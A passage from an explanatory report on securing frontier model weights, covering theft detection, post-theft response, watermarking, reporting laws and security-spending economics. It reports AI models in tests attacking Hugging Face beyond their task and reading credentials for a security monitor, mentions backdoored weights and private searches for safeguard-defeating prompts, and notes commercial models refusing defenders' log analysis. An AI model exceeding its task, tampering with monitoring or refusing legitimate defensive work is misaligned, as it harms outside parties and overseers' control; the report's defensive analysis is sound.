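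Response time has to include the time it takes someone to understand the alarm. Twenty-two days passed between the June alert and the one that led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. By then, OpenAI's systems had recorded plenty of evidence, including a model's reasoning that it was attacking an outside company and might be exceeding its task. More sensors would not obviously have helped. The company lacked someone who had seen all of this evidence and had the authority to stop a test.

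The models were also not very stealthy. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. These failures gave defenders many chances to notice the intrusion, but also a lot of activity to review. A careful state operation would leave fewer traces, so Hugging Face's two and a half days looks more like a good result against a noisy attacker than what a developer should expect against an intelligence agency.

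Even that good result would not have been enough without a limit on outbound data. In two and a half days, a thief sending 1 TB a day would have taken the 1 TB model twice. Under the earlier example's limit of 5 GB a day, the thief would have sent 12.5 GB, about 1 percent of the model, or a fifth of it after 16-fold compression. The intrusion also happened largely over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

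Intruders can also attack the monitoring system. Axios reported that during the July incident, the models read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An attacker with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool or learn what it records.

### Which thefts detection can interrupt

A developer is most likely to notice a theft in time if the transfer is slow. If the developer checks outgoing text and the thief can send only 5 GB a day, the developer has about a two-in-three chance of noticing before a full-size copy is complete, even assuming the median detection time for espionage. Better monitoring around the weights should improve those odds. If the thief compresses the weights, most of this advantage is lost and the developer would need to notice within days, as Hugging Face did but most victims of espionage do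 not.

Detection can interrupt noisy attackers before they reach the weights. Criminals who use AI to try thousands of approaches are fast, but they set off many alarms, and the company can program its systems to suspend an account automatically. Software has enough time to act in the hours between the theft of a token and the attacker gaining full control, but people can act in time only if someone is on duty, understands the alert and has the authority to disconnect the system without asking for permission.

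Detecting an intrusion after several weeks still helps if the intruder is only using the model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can then cut off access. The contractors at Anthropic lost their access to Mythos Preview, but a thief who had copied the weights would still have the model.

A state that can wait is much less likely to be noticed in time. Its operators may use a real employee's account, avoid the machines that run security software and send nothing until they have everything ready. If the weights can then leave the network within minutes or hours, only an automatic cut-off can stop the transfer in time, and the operators may have studied or disabled it beforehand. An insider whose job includes copying the weights and who leaves with a drive is no easier to detect. The copying looks like ordinary work, so detection depends on an alarm at the building's exit.

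Some developers will therefore learn of a theft only after it is over, perhaps from an outsider and perhaps after the relevant logs have expired. They may have to decide how to respond without knowing for certain whether anyone took the weights.

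## What can be done after weights are stolen

Once a thief has a usable copy of the weights, no backup, court order or software update can undo the theft. Preparing for a theft can still reduce the harm, though some people consider it a waste of money because the loss is permanent. The harm that follows depends on what the thief does with the model over the following months, and the developer, governments and likely targets can all affect that.

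It is hard to say how much developers can affect what happens after a theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025 (the Meta and Mistral cases that RAND counted were leaks). The nearest comparison is with models whose weights the developer publishes. A stolen model poses similar risks, but it may have no safeguards, and whoever holds it has no customers or reputation to protect.

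A rough calculation suggests how much a response plan might help. Suppose a stolen model causes harm at a constant rate for 26 weeks, until openly published models catch up, and a good response halves the harm from the week it takes effect. If the theft is discovered immediately, a prepared developer whose response takes effect four weeks later prevents 42 percent of the harm. An unprepared developer that needs twelve weeks prevents 27 percent, about 15 percentage points less. If nobody discovers the theft until week 20, even the prepared developer prevents only 4 percent.

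These numbers are invented, and the halving is the most doubtful of them. The calculation also leaves out any successor the thief builds with the model, and the response might not affect that successor at all.

### Finding out what the thief has

The developer still has to expel the intruder, who could otherwise take the next model too. Skilled intruders usually keep several ways in, and closing just one warns them that they've been detected. Investigators therefore often map every foothold quietly and close them all at once. If weights may still be leaving, they have to cut the connection immediately. Either way, they need clean machines and a communication channel the intruder can't read. Expulsion can fail without anyone knowing, especially if investigators never learn how the intruder got in, which Microsoft never did after its signing key was stolen.

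An intruder who can read the weights may also be able to change them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that attackers could give a model hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when it recognises a particular kind of customer. The developer can check for direct tampering by comparing its weights with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Staff have to record the checksum when training ends and store it where the intruder can't alter it. The checksum wouldn't reveal poisoned training data, because the weights would already be compromised when staff recorded it.

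Records of outbound traffic can help establish how much of a model the thief took. For example, a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold is 62.5 GB. If an independent meter shows that at most 20 GB of unexplained data left the building, the thief has no more than a third of the model at that level of compression. This reasoning fails if the thief compressed the model much further or carried it out on a drive. It also requires logs that go back to the start of the intrusion, which no one can create afterwards.

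The best outcome is that the thief copied only encrypted weights and never had the key. The developer can then re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one, including those in backups. As long as the encryption holds, the thief cannot use the stolen copy. To be sure the thief never had the key, the developer needs to have kept it in separate hardware that records each use. However, a capable attacker is likely to copy the weights from a server that is running the model, where they are already decrypted. In that case, destroying the key does not help.

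### Recognising the stolen model

If a suspicious model appears, the developer needs to know whether it is the stolen one. One way to check is with a behavioural fingerprint, a set of unusual questions to which the developer's model gives characteristic answers. Investigators put the same questions to the suspicious model and compare the results. They can prepare the questions after the theft, because the developer still has the original. However, a thief can change the answers by training the model further. A match may also result from distillation rather than theft of the weights. The developer can get stronger evidence by training its model to give a particular answer to a secret question, but it has to do this before the theft.

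Another method is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit message by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer of a small model. The message can record the time and the server or data centre, so each copy carries a different mark and investigators can tell which one the thief took. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one AI chip. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still recover the message without errors.

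The watermark study didn't test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it. Compression might also damage it. To restore a compressed model, the researchers who compressed it trained it on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. Even so, watermarking takes so few resources that a developer loses little by using it.

Investigators need access to the weights to read the watermark, so they could check a copy that someone posts online or that police seize, but not one that a spy agency runs on a closed network. Identifying a stolen copy doesn't stop anyone from using it. The watermark is mainly useful for confirming the theft, showing which system to repair and providing evidence for a prosecution.

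### Warning others and fixing software

Unlike a developer, a government can use its intelligence services to find out who has the model and order power companies to take precautions. Governments need to know quickly what the model can do, so the developer should have a current summary of the model's abilities and staff who are cleared to discuss classified information. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where frontier developers and security agencies can share intelligence about threats. They propose it as a defence against tampering, but it would be equally useful for responding to theft.

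The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how slow a warning can be. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the company that OpenAI's models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). Most of that time passed before OpenAI's investigators had linked the models to the attack, so a list of emergency contacts would have saved a day at most.

If the stolen model is good at hacking, the developer can use its own copy to look for the flaws the thief is likely to find. It can then report them privately to the software's maintainers, who write fixes for users to install. The developer may have far more chips than the thief and so be able to search faster, but it can't make users install the fixes. Even the agency in CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise needed more than two weeks to patch one breached server. Attackers can also learn from each fix where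 the flaw was, which puts users who delay installing it at greater risk.

Defenders also need a model that will help them. Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, and James says they were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. A developer could avoid this by arranging in advance for trusted defenders to use its model with fewer restrictions.

Patching software protects only against cyberattacks. If the stolen model's most worrying ability is helping people make biological weapons, the comparable defense is a vaccine or better screening of DNA orders, and neither is likely to be ready within weeks.

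### Restricting the thief

Governments can try to limit the thief's computing power, although a single copy of the model needs little to run. Eight AI chips with 150 GB of memory each can hold a 1 TB model, and many organisations own a server of that size. Running 10,000 copies at once would take 80,000 such chips. Limits on chip sales therefore can't stop a state from using the model, but they could reduce how many hacking campaigns or research projects it runs at the same time. These limits work slowly and have little effect on a state that already has large data centres. A criminal group that rents its servers is easier to restrict, if cloud companies check their customers' identities.

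Prosecution works best against insiders and criminals within reach of the police. If officers arrest a disgruntled employee within hours of the theft, they may seize the only copy, though they could never be certain that no others exist. A foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to stand trial. Sanctions can still deter companies from buying services built on the stolen model, but governments first need evidence they are willing to make public, and assembling it may take months.

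The developer also has to reconsider its own releases. Someone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use them against the developer's public service, so the developer may have to retrain or replace the public version. It should postpone training a successor until it trusts its network again. If it had withheld the stolen model from the public because the model was good at hacking, it now has a reason to give defenders access sooner. Releasing the model to everyone would still add to the danger, because criminals who don't have the stolen weights could then use it too.

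### An illustrative scenario

In this invented case, an allied intelligence agency tells a developer on a Monday morning that a rival state is running the developer's newest model, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The agency supplies a fragment of the weights, and the developer confirms it is genuine. The model's abilities are realistic. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and tests had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

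| Time after confirmation | Step | What has to exist already | Without that preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 to 1 | A response leader takes charge and moves all discussion to a separate channel | A named leader with authority to shut systems down, and a channel outside the company network | **Fails:** the intruder may read the plans |
| Hours 1 to 6 | Staff isolate every store of weights and save the logs | A complete list of copies and a tested cut-off | **Fails** for any copy that staff have forgotten |
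| Hours 6 to 24 | The developer briefs its government on what the model can do | Cleared staff, known contacts and recent test results | Takes days longer |
| Hours 24 to 72 | Analysts work out when the weights left and from which server | Old logs and a watermark | **Fails:** nobody can add either one afterwards |
| Days 4 to 7 | Officials warn likely targets, and the developer's copy starts looking for flaws | Contacts at software projects, reserved chips and a version of the model that helps defenders | Takes weeks longer |
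| Weeks 2 to 4 | Maintainers issue fixes, and operators install them | Operators' records of the software they run | **Fails** on systems that nobody has listed |
| Weeks 5 to 12 | Governments decide on sanctions and chip limits, and the developer resumes training on rebuilt systems | Legal powers, agreed thresholds for action and clean backups | Takes months longer |

The hardest decision in the first six hours is how much to shut down. Disconnecting the servers that answer customers would stop the product, but it wouldn't affect the copy the state already has. The developer could instead isolate its training systems and stored weights, which protects the next model, and leave the public service running with its cap on outbound data. It can do this only if it has already separated the two networks.

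By the end of the week, the developer may be finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them. If its model finds 500 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 100 a week, the last fix comes five weeks later, and users then need time to install it. Somebody has to decide which software to fix first. Hospitals, power companies and the makers of widely used network equipment would have strong claims to priority, but if officials haven't agreed on an order beforehand, they will spend the second week arguing about it.

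The fixes also don't remove the state from systems it has already entered. Every likely target has to search for intruders as well as install updates, and some will miss intruders who are there. The response can still make later attacks harder and protect organisations that the state hasn't reached.

### Legal duties to report a theft

Three sets of rules deal with theft of weights from frontier developers: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025); New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Only the EU code covers a theft that has not yet injured anyone.

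| Rule | Covers a theft with no injury? | Deadline for an incident it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
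| EU code of practice | Yes | Five days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

In California, theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour reporting deadline also applies only to such incidents. Harm from a catastrophe counts too, but only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the harm comes from a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A developer might therefore never have to report a theft even if a state's officers directed the stolen model to copy secrets for years.

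Lawmakers in both states considered broader rules. In California, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis for the state legislature. The original RAISE Act, in the earlier text from the New York State Senate, covered theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. The theft in the scenario would probably have met that test. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large developer that fails to report a covered incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

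The EU code requires a report even if the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in a serious breach. This almost certainly covers theft by a human, because the code lists exfiltration of weights as an example and defines it to include access or transfer by an unauthorised actor. The wording is still awkward for an ordinary theft, since it refers to breaches that the model's "involvement" led to, and a stolen model is the target of the breach, not its cause.

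The developer in the scenario would have to send the EU's AI Office a report by Saturday. The report has to describe what happened, what the developer has done and what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, an incident can count as resolved even if the developer doesn't get the weights back. The developer has to repair the harm "if possible" and assess and reduce the remaining risks, which is close to what recovery planning can realistically achieve.

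The Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to the code but Meta refused.

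All of these deadlines start when the developer learns something, so they can speed up a warning only from a company that knows about a theft. A developer can report earlier than the law requires, and in the scenario it would have to tell its government within a day for the rest of the plan to work.

### The lack of published plans

No frontier developer or government appears to have published a plan or exercise specifically for stolen weights. Developers may have private plans, and they have good reason to keep the details from attackers, but outsiders can't check whether such plans exist or work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents. A quiet theft doesn't count as one, so a company could meet that requirement without a plan for quiet thefts.

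CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, and used them to develop a guide for cooperation between companies and government. The first, in June 2024, had more than 50 participants. The exercise's published scenario included AI-assisted phishing and an employee whom attackers tricked into downloading a malicious model, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy. That scenario tests how a company handles a malicious model entering its systems, but not how it responds when its own model is stolen.

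The US government has at least recognised the gap. *AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 presentation by Raunak and Cihon, listed model theft among the incidents that response teams should be ready for. Raunak and Cihon work at NIST and its centre for AI standards, which planned to update their guidance on responding to cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI.

The most relevant exercises, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the first round, criminals misused a model whose developer the government had funded, so ministers could still put pressure on the company. The second round introduced an openly published rival model with the same abilities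 and few safeguards. Nobody could switch that model off, just as nobody can switch off a stolen copy.

The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. They couldn't judge the model's risks without relying on its developer, and they didn't know which of their own systems were most exposed. Most of these problems would also arise in the theft scenario, and officials could work on all of them before a theft. The officials also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence. The exercises can't show how much harm a better-prepared government would prevent, since the attacks were fictional.

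### Whether planning makes theft seem acceptable

One objection to a recovery plan is that it makes theft look like an ordinary business risk. Executives who have seen an hour-by-hour plan may believe that the company could cope with a theft, and become less willing to accept the cost and inconvenience of strong barriers. A developer might also cite the plan to persuade regulators to let it train a dangerous model on a weakly protected network.

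Advocates of recovery planning can reply that hospitals rehearse for fires without becoming careless about them. An honest exercise may even strengthen the case for prevention, because executives learn from it that a state that has stolen the model will keep it whatever they do. Much of the preparation also helps a developer protect its weights before a theft, including a complete list of copies, long-lasting logs and separately stored keys, and a watermark costs almost nothing to add.

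The reply works for a plan that states its limits clearly, but a company under commercial pressure may prefer a reassuring one. It may also avoid planning because its leaders would have to admit that their defences could fail. A developer can reduce both risks by having outsiders run the exercise and by including in the plan an estimate of the harm that would remain if every step worked. In the scenario, that harm would include all the state's break-ins before the fixes arrived.

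## Does spending on prevention crowd out detection and response?

Crowding out happens when giving money, staff or attention to one kind of security reduces what another kind receives. Executives might become complacent about alarms and recovery plans if they have strong barriers, or about barriers if they have a recovery plan.

Spending on prevention could crowd out detection and response by using up a fixed budget, occupying scarce staff and managers, or creating false confidence. The right remedy depends on which of these is happening, because a bigger budget won't quickly produce experienced engineers and may make overconfident leaders more confident.

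### Money, people and confidence

Detection can be expensive, which makes it a tempting place to save money. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) estimated that an intrusion detection system cost healthcare organisations $354.50 per user over three years, while a firewall, encryption, a spam filter and a login system together cost $323.90. An organisation that gave up intrusion detection could therefore buy all four. These prices are more than a decade old and exclude the wages of the people who read the alerts.

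Money is probably the least rigid limit on security at a frontier developer, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually find more if its leaders want to. Engineers who understand both security and AI clusters are harder to find, so the same few people may have to design the preventive controls, tune the alerts and rehearse the response.

Moving analysts to prevention work can hurt detection at first and help it later. In the earlier example, a team of ten analysts could investigate 50 of 500 daily alerts. If three of them leave to work on barriers, the other seven can investigate only 35. But if the finished barriers prevent 400 of the daily alerts, those seven can investigate 35 of the remaining 100, and all ten could investigate half. The harm from the temporary shortage depends on how long the project takes, which could be a month for faster patching or several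 years for building shielded data centres.

Managers' attention is harder to replace than analysts' time. The executives who have to approve the buildings and chip orders for an isolated network also have to decide who may shut down a production service in the middle of the night. That decision costs almost nothing, but it is easy to postpone.

False confidence can also reduce detection, even when a company has plenty of money and staff. Leaders who have paid for an isolated network may conclude that nobody can get in and stop asking whether anyone would notice an intruder. A company with poor detection also records few incidents, which its managers may take as a sign of good security. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* describes a simulation of companies that pay for incident response only after incidents become frequent, severe or costly. In the simulation,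 these companies build the capability too late and get caught in a self-reinforcing loop that keeps managers unaware of the risk.

Some evidence suggests that security chiefs are not overconfident. In a ServiceNow survey cited in Jalali's *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2017), only 19 percent of security chiefs were confident that their companies could deal with an incident effectively. But ServiceNow sells software for managing incidents, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Security chiefs may also be much less confident than the executives who set their budgets.

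### A model of the first purchase

A developer loses its weights if an attacker gets in and nobody detects the attacker in time:

chance of loss = chance of entry × (1 − chance of detection in time)

Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of catching an intruder in time and can afford only one of two equally priced projects this year. The detection project would raise that chance to 50 percent. The prevention project would cut criminals' chance of getting in from 50 percent to 10 percent, but a top-tier state's chance only from 95 percent to 85 percent. These numbers are invented.

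| What the developer buys | Chance of losing the weights to criminals | Chance of losing them to a top-tier state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 40% | 76% |
| Prevention | 8% | 68% |
| Detection | 25% | 47.5% |
| Both | 5% | 42.5% |
| Prevention that also raises timely detection to 40% | 6% | 51% |
| Detection that raises timely detection only to 25% | 37.5% | 71% |

The better first purchase is prevention against the criminals and detection against the state. The detection project cuts the risk from either attacker by 37.5 percent, because it lowers the share of intruders who escape timely detection from 80 percent to 50 percent. Prevention is therefore better only if it cuts an attacker's chance of entry by more than that. It cuts the criminals' chance by 80 percent but the state's by only about 11 percent.

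A real developer has to worry about both attackers. If each tries once, the expected number of thefts is 0.76 if the developer buys prevention and 0.725 if it buys detection. These are so close that the choice depends on which theft would do more harm.

The result changes if prevention also makes intruders easier to spot, for example because only a few approved programs can access the weights. If the prevention project also raised timely detection to 40 percent, the chance of losing the weights to the state would fall to 51 percent, close to what the detection project achieves. To match the detection project, it would have to raise timely detection to about 44 percent.

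Late alarms also favor prevention. If a new monitoring system detects half of all intrusions, but only a quarter of all intrusions before the weights are stolen, the state's chance of success falls only to 71 percent, and prevention is slightly better. The detection project beats prevention only if it raises the chance of catching the state in time above about 28 percent.

The example also favors detection by assuming that a state is as easy to catch as a criminal. Suppose the developer has only a 5 percent chance of catching the state in time, and the detection project raises this to 15 percent. The prevention and detection projects then leave the same risk, about 81 percent. Expecting a state to get in therefore justifies buying detection first only if the developer also has reason to think that the new detection would work against that state.

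In the model, a sensible decision about ordinary attackers can also crowd out detection that would help against a state. Before the developer strengthens its barriers, the detection project reduces the criminals' chance of success by 15 percentage points. Afterwards it reduces that chance by only 3 points, so a manager who thinks mainly about criminals will see little reason to fund it. Yet with the stronger barriers in place, the project still reduces the state's chance of success by 25.5 points, down from 28.5.

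False confidence can cancel the benefit of prevention against a state attacker. Suppose that after buying prevention, the developer neglects its monitoring and timely detection drops from 20 percent to 10. The chance of losing the weights to criminals is then 9 percent, down from 40 before the spending. The chance of losing them to the state is 76.5 percent, slightly higher than before. Criminals probably account for most of the attacks the developer sees, so its records would show a large improvement.

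### How much to spend, and when to wait

The standard economic model of security spending is about the total amount, not how to divide it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The company's net gain from security is:

net gain = (v − S) × L − z

Here *z* is the amount the company spends, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra security, and *S* is the chance that an attack succeeds with it. *L* is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar.

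For example, suppose a breach would cost $100 million, there is a 50 percent chance of an attack, and an attack has a 40 percent chance of succeeding. The expected loss is $20 million. If spending $1 million on security halves the chance of success, $2 million cuts it to a third of its original level, and $3 million cuts it to a quarter, the best amount to spend is about $3.5 million, or 17 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best amount never exceeds 37 percent of the expected loss, which would be $7.4 million here. Under other assumptions, the best amount can be higher.

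Gordon and Loeb also found that a company should sometimes spend little on its most vulnerable information, because that information may be too expensive to protect. Applied mechanically to model weights, this would mean that a developer should spend little on stopping a top-tier state if it expects that state to succeed anyway. But Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model, and they counted only the company's own losses. Most of the harm from stolen weights might fall on other people, so the 37 percent ceiling shouldn't limit what society wants a developer to spend.

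The model still helps explain crowding out because its reasoning applies to each part of a budget. The next dollar should go wherever it reduces expected loss most. If the first million dollars spent on prevention does much more good than the tenth, a developer that has already spent nine million on prevention may do better to spend the next million on detection, even if prevention was the right place to start.

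Economists have also argued that it can be rational to leave some holes open until attackers find them. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces 25 possible threats and is unsure which would be cheapest to exploit. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest route still open, if the attack is profitable. The defender can then close that route.

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who gets only one chance to invest buys 12 defences, suffers successful attacks in 2.4 percent of rounds and earns a return of 31.2 percent on security spending. A defender who can add more later starts with nine defences. It suffers successful attacks more often, in 6.1 percent of rounds, but earns a higher return of 52.8 percent because it spends less on defences against attacks that never come. With high uncertainty, the defender with one chance buys nothing, while the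 defender who can add more later still starts with seven defences.

Something similar happened when British banks introduced chips and PINs for payment cards. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then introduced card readers for online payments.

Waiting works in this model because each loss is small. The asset is worth $1 million and a successful attack costs $25,000, so the defender can afford several and learn from them. A developer can't learn to protect its weights this way, because it may lose the whole asset in the first successful attack. It can still learn from red-team exercises, from thefts at other companies and from intrusions that it stops early.

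Waiting to see which routes attackers use before defending them also depends on detection. A bank finds out about card fraud when customers complain, but a developer gets no such complaints when a spy copies a file. If it leaves some routes open and doesn't notice when someone uses them, it faces more attacks without learning from them.

### Resetting systems against unseen intruders

A defender may not know that an intruder is there, so it has to decide how often to clean its systems without waiting for proof. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this problem as a game. An attacker and a defender each have a button that takes control of a shared resource, such as a password or a server. Neither can see when the other presses, but pressing the button reveals who had control until that moment. Players gain one point for each second of control and lose one for each press,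 so a defender who controls the resource for 70 seconds out of 100 and presses ten times scores 60.

For a company, pressing the button means changing a password or rebuilding a server from a clean copy. If this takes far fewer resources than breaking in, the defender can do it so often that the attacker gives up. An attacker who learns that a company rebuilds its servers every Sunday can break in again every Monday, so van Dijk and colleagues recommend random intervals against attackers who adapt. They also found that any information about the opponent's moves helps, so monitoring and resets are more useful together than alone.

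This is good advice for login keys and servers, but it fits weights less well because an attacker needs to copy them only once. When van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to long-running intrusions, they have in mind an attacker who wants lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission".

Resets can still slow a theft if outgoing data is capped. In the earlier example, a thief needs 12.5 days to send out a compressed model. If the developer rebuilds its servers about once a week and the thief needs six days to get back in each time, the thief can send data on only one day a week. The theft then takes about three months and requires 13 separate break-ins, each of which somebody might notice. The developer would need barriers that slow re-entry, a cap on outgoing data and regular rebuilds, and dropping any one would weaken the other two.

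### When barriers and alarms interfere

In *Configuration of and Interaction Between Information Security Technologies*, Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Cavusoglu (2009) studied a company with a firewall, which blocks suspicious outsiders, and an intrusion detection system, which flags suspicious behaviour by people already inside. The company could be worse off with both tools than with one if they were poorly configured, even if each would have helped on its own. With the best settings, the two never conflicted, and each either increased the other's value or partly replaced it, depending on the company's circumstances.

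*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, an earlier working paper (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007), explains how the conflict arises. In its model, a good alarm system deters users from misbehaving, so the company can safely let in more outsiders. A firewall left on its default settings may then turn away useful customers and partners who are worth more to the company than the extra protection.

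In one numerical example, a company that adds detection benefits from slightly reducing prevention. A firewall that works alone should block 54.8 percent of illegitimate outsiders, although it will also block 13.4 percent of legitimate ones. Once the company adds an intrusion detection system, it should relax the firewall to block 49.4 percent of illegitimate outsiders and 9.5 percent of legitimate ones.

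A weak intrusion detection system can be worse than none. In the model, a system helps only if the share of intruders it catches is at least an intruder's gain from success divided by the penalty for getting caught. If the gain is 8 and the penalty is 10, the system has to catch 80 percent of intruders. Below that level, the company checks users who haven't set off an alarm less often than it would without the system, and more users misbehave. This resembles false confidence, although everyone in the model behaves rationally.

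An AI developer should be careful in applying these results because the alarm's value comes largely from the threat of punishment, which does little to deter foreign intelligence officers. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that detection is worth less when penalties are hard to enforce. They also assume that a company that catches an intruder can prevent or recover part of the damage. For model weights, that is true only if the company catches the intruder before the copy is complete.

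Their advice for companies that gain little from outside access fits a weight store better. They say such a company should shut outsiders out completely and use intrusion detection to watch its insiders, and they give military systems as a possible example. A developer that followed this advice would combine the isolation that prevention advocates want with the internal monitoring that supporters of assume breach want.

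### A simulation game for security managers

Real managers may not behave like the rational defenders in these models. Jalali tested this with an online game in which players run a company's security for five simulated years and try to maximize total profit. At the start of each year, they can put between 0 and 5 percent of the IT budget into each of prevention, detection and response. Spending reduces profits immediately, but the protection takes time to build. Five cyberattacks occur in each run.

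The players were 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, who averaged 15 years' experience, and 29 master's students with no experience. Each group played for ten minutes with attacks at fixed times and another ten with attacks at random times. Together they completed 1,479 runs.

The professionals did not do significantly better than the students in either version. Players who invested early earned less at first but did much better once the attacks began. Experience did not make players more likely to do so. Jalali concludes that experienced managers understand the delay in building security no better than beginners do.

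Jalali also reports that the professionals learned from repeated play, because those who completed more runs achieved higher best scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who plays 12 times will usually have a higher best score than someone who plays five times, even without learning anything. The students, a smaller group, also showed slightly stronger correlations (0.39 and 0.34, against the professionals' 0.35 and 0.32), but theirs weren't statistically significant.

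The game can't show whether spending on prevention crowds out detection and response. Players who bought only prevention did badly because Jalali built the game so that a simulated company without detection and response can't find or repair its infected systems. The game also lets players repair the damage from an attack, but a developer can't undo the theft of its weights. Jalali did not study which of the three areas managers should build first.

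Many organisations seemed to consider prevention and detection but ignore response, according to a remark in the paper based on Jalali's work with managers rather than on the experiment. If AI developers do the same, response is the function most at risk of neglect.

### Early and late spending in hospitals

Kwon and Johnson used records of security spending and breaches at 2,386 American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. They called spending proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came afterwards. They then compared the two using a statistical model of how long organisations go without a breach.

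Proactive spending was associated with fewer breaches and was more cost-effective than reactive spending. In one version of the analysis, which valued each security product at its price, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4 percent lower rate of breaches, while reactive spending had no detectable association with the rate.

The study's results support investing early, in detection as well as in barriers, but they don't show which of the two should come first. The security products that Kwon and Johnson counted included intrusion detection and antivirus software. Timing determined how they classified a hospital, so one that bought intrusion detection before its first breach counted as proactive, while one that bought a firewall after a breach counted as reactive. The study still seems to favour prevention, partly because of the title of Johnson's (2013) summary for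 general readers, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

The design has other limits. Hospitals that invest early may be better managed in ways that prevent breaches. Kwon and Johnson tried to correct for such differences, but such corrections can fail. Hospitals can report only the breaches they discover, so one with poor detection may look safer than it is. The breaches also involve patient records, which are valuable to criminals but rarely attract an operation with a thousand people and years to work.

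The 4 percent reduction shrank to about 1 percent when an organisation was under outside regulatory pressure. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, suggests that such organisations may try to satisfy the rules instead of analysing their own threats. Later work on American hospitals by Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguishes organisations that adopt security practices in substance from those that adopt them more symbolically, and links this difference to how much they benefit from the spending. A developer could likewise gain false confidence by buying a monitoring system to satisfy an auditor and then leaving nobody on duty to read its alerts.

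### What budget figures could show

None of this research measured crowding out at an AI developer, or followed one company's detection spending as its prevention spending rose. A survey that reports only how companies divide their budgets could suggest crowding out even where detection spending had grown. Suppose a developer spends $6 million on prevention and $4 million on detection one year, then $12 million and $5 million the next. Detection's share falls from 40 percent to 29 percent, although its budget grows by a quarter.

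Spending is also hard to categorize. An egress limit might count as prevention in one company's accounts and detection in another's, and an engineer who works on both may not be counted under either. Many budget surveys also come from security vendors, which have an interest in showing that customers spend too little on the kinds of products they sell.

A developer could get better evidence from its own systems. Before starting a large prevention project, it could have a red team try to reach a harmless file standing in for the weights, and record how long the defenders take to notice and to cut the connection. It could repeat the exercise halfway through the project and at the end. If the defenders become slower while the barriers get stronger, prevention may be crowding out detection, and the developer can move people back to detection before a real intrusion.

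## What developers and security standards actually emphasise

Outsiders rarely see the results of such tests, and no frontier developer appears to publish a budget that separates prevention from detection. They therefore have to look for signs of crowding out in the controls that developers describe in public. Sorting these controls by the six NIST functions shows what developers choose to disclose, which may be quite different from what they fund.

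If a company lists hardware login keys and round-the-clock monitoring as one item each, the two look equal even though their costs could differ widely. Two $50 keys for each of 3,000 employees would cost $300,000, while 40 monitoring analysts at $300,000 each would cost $12 million a year.

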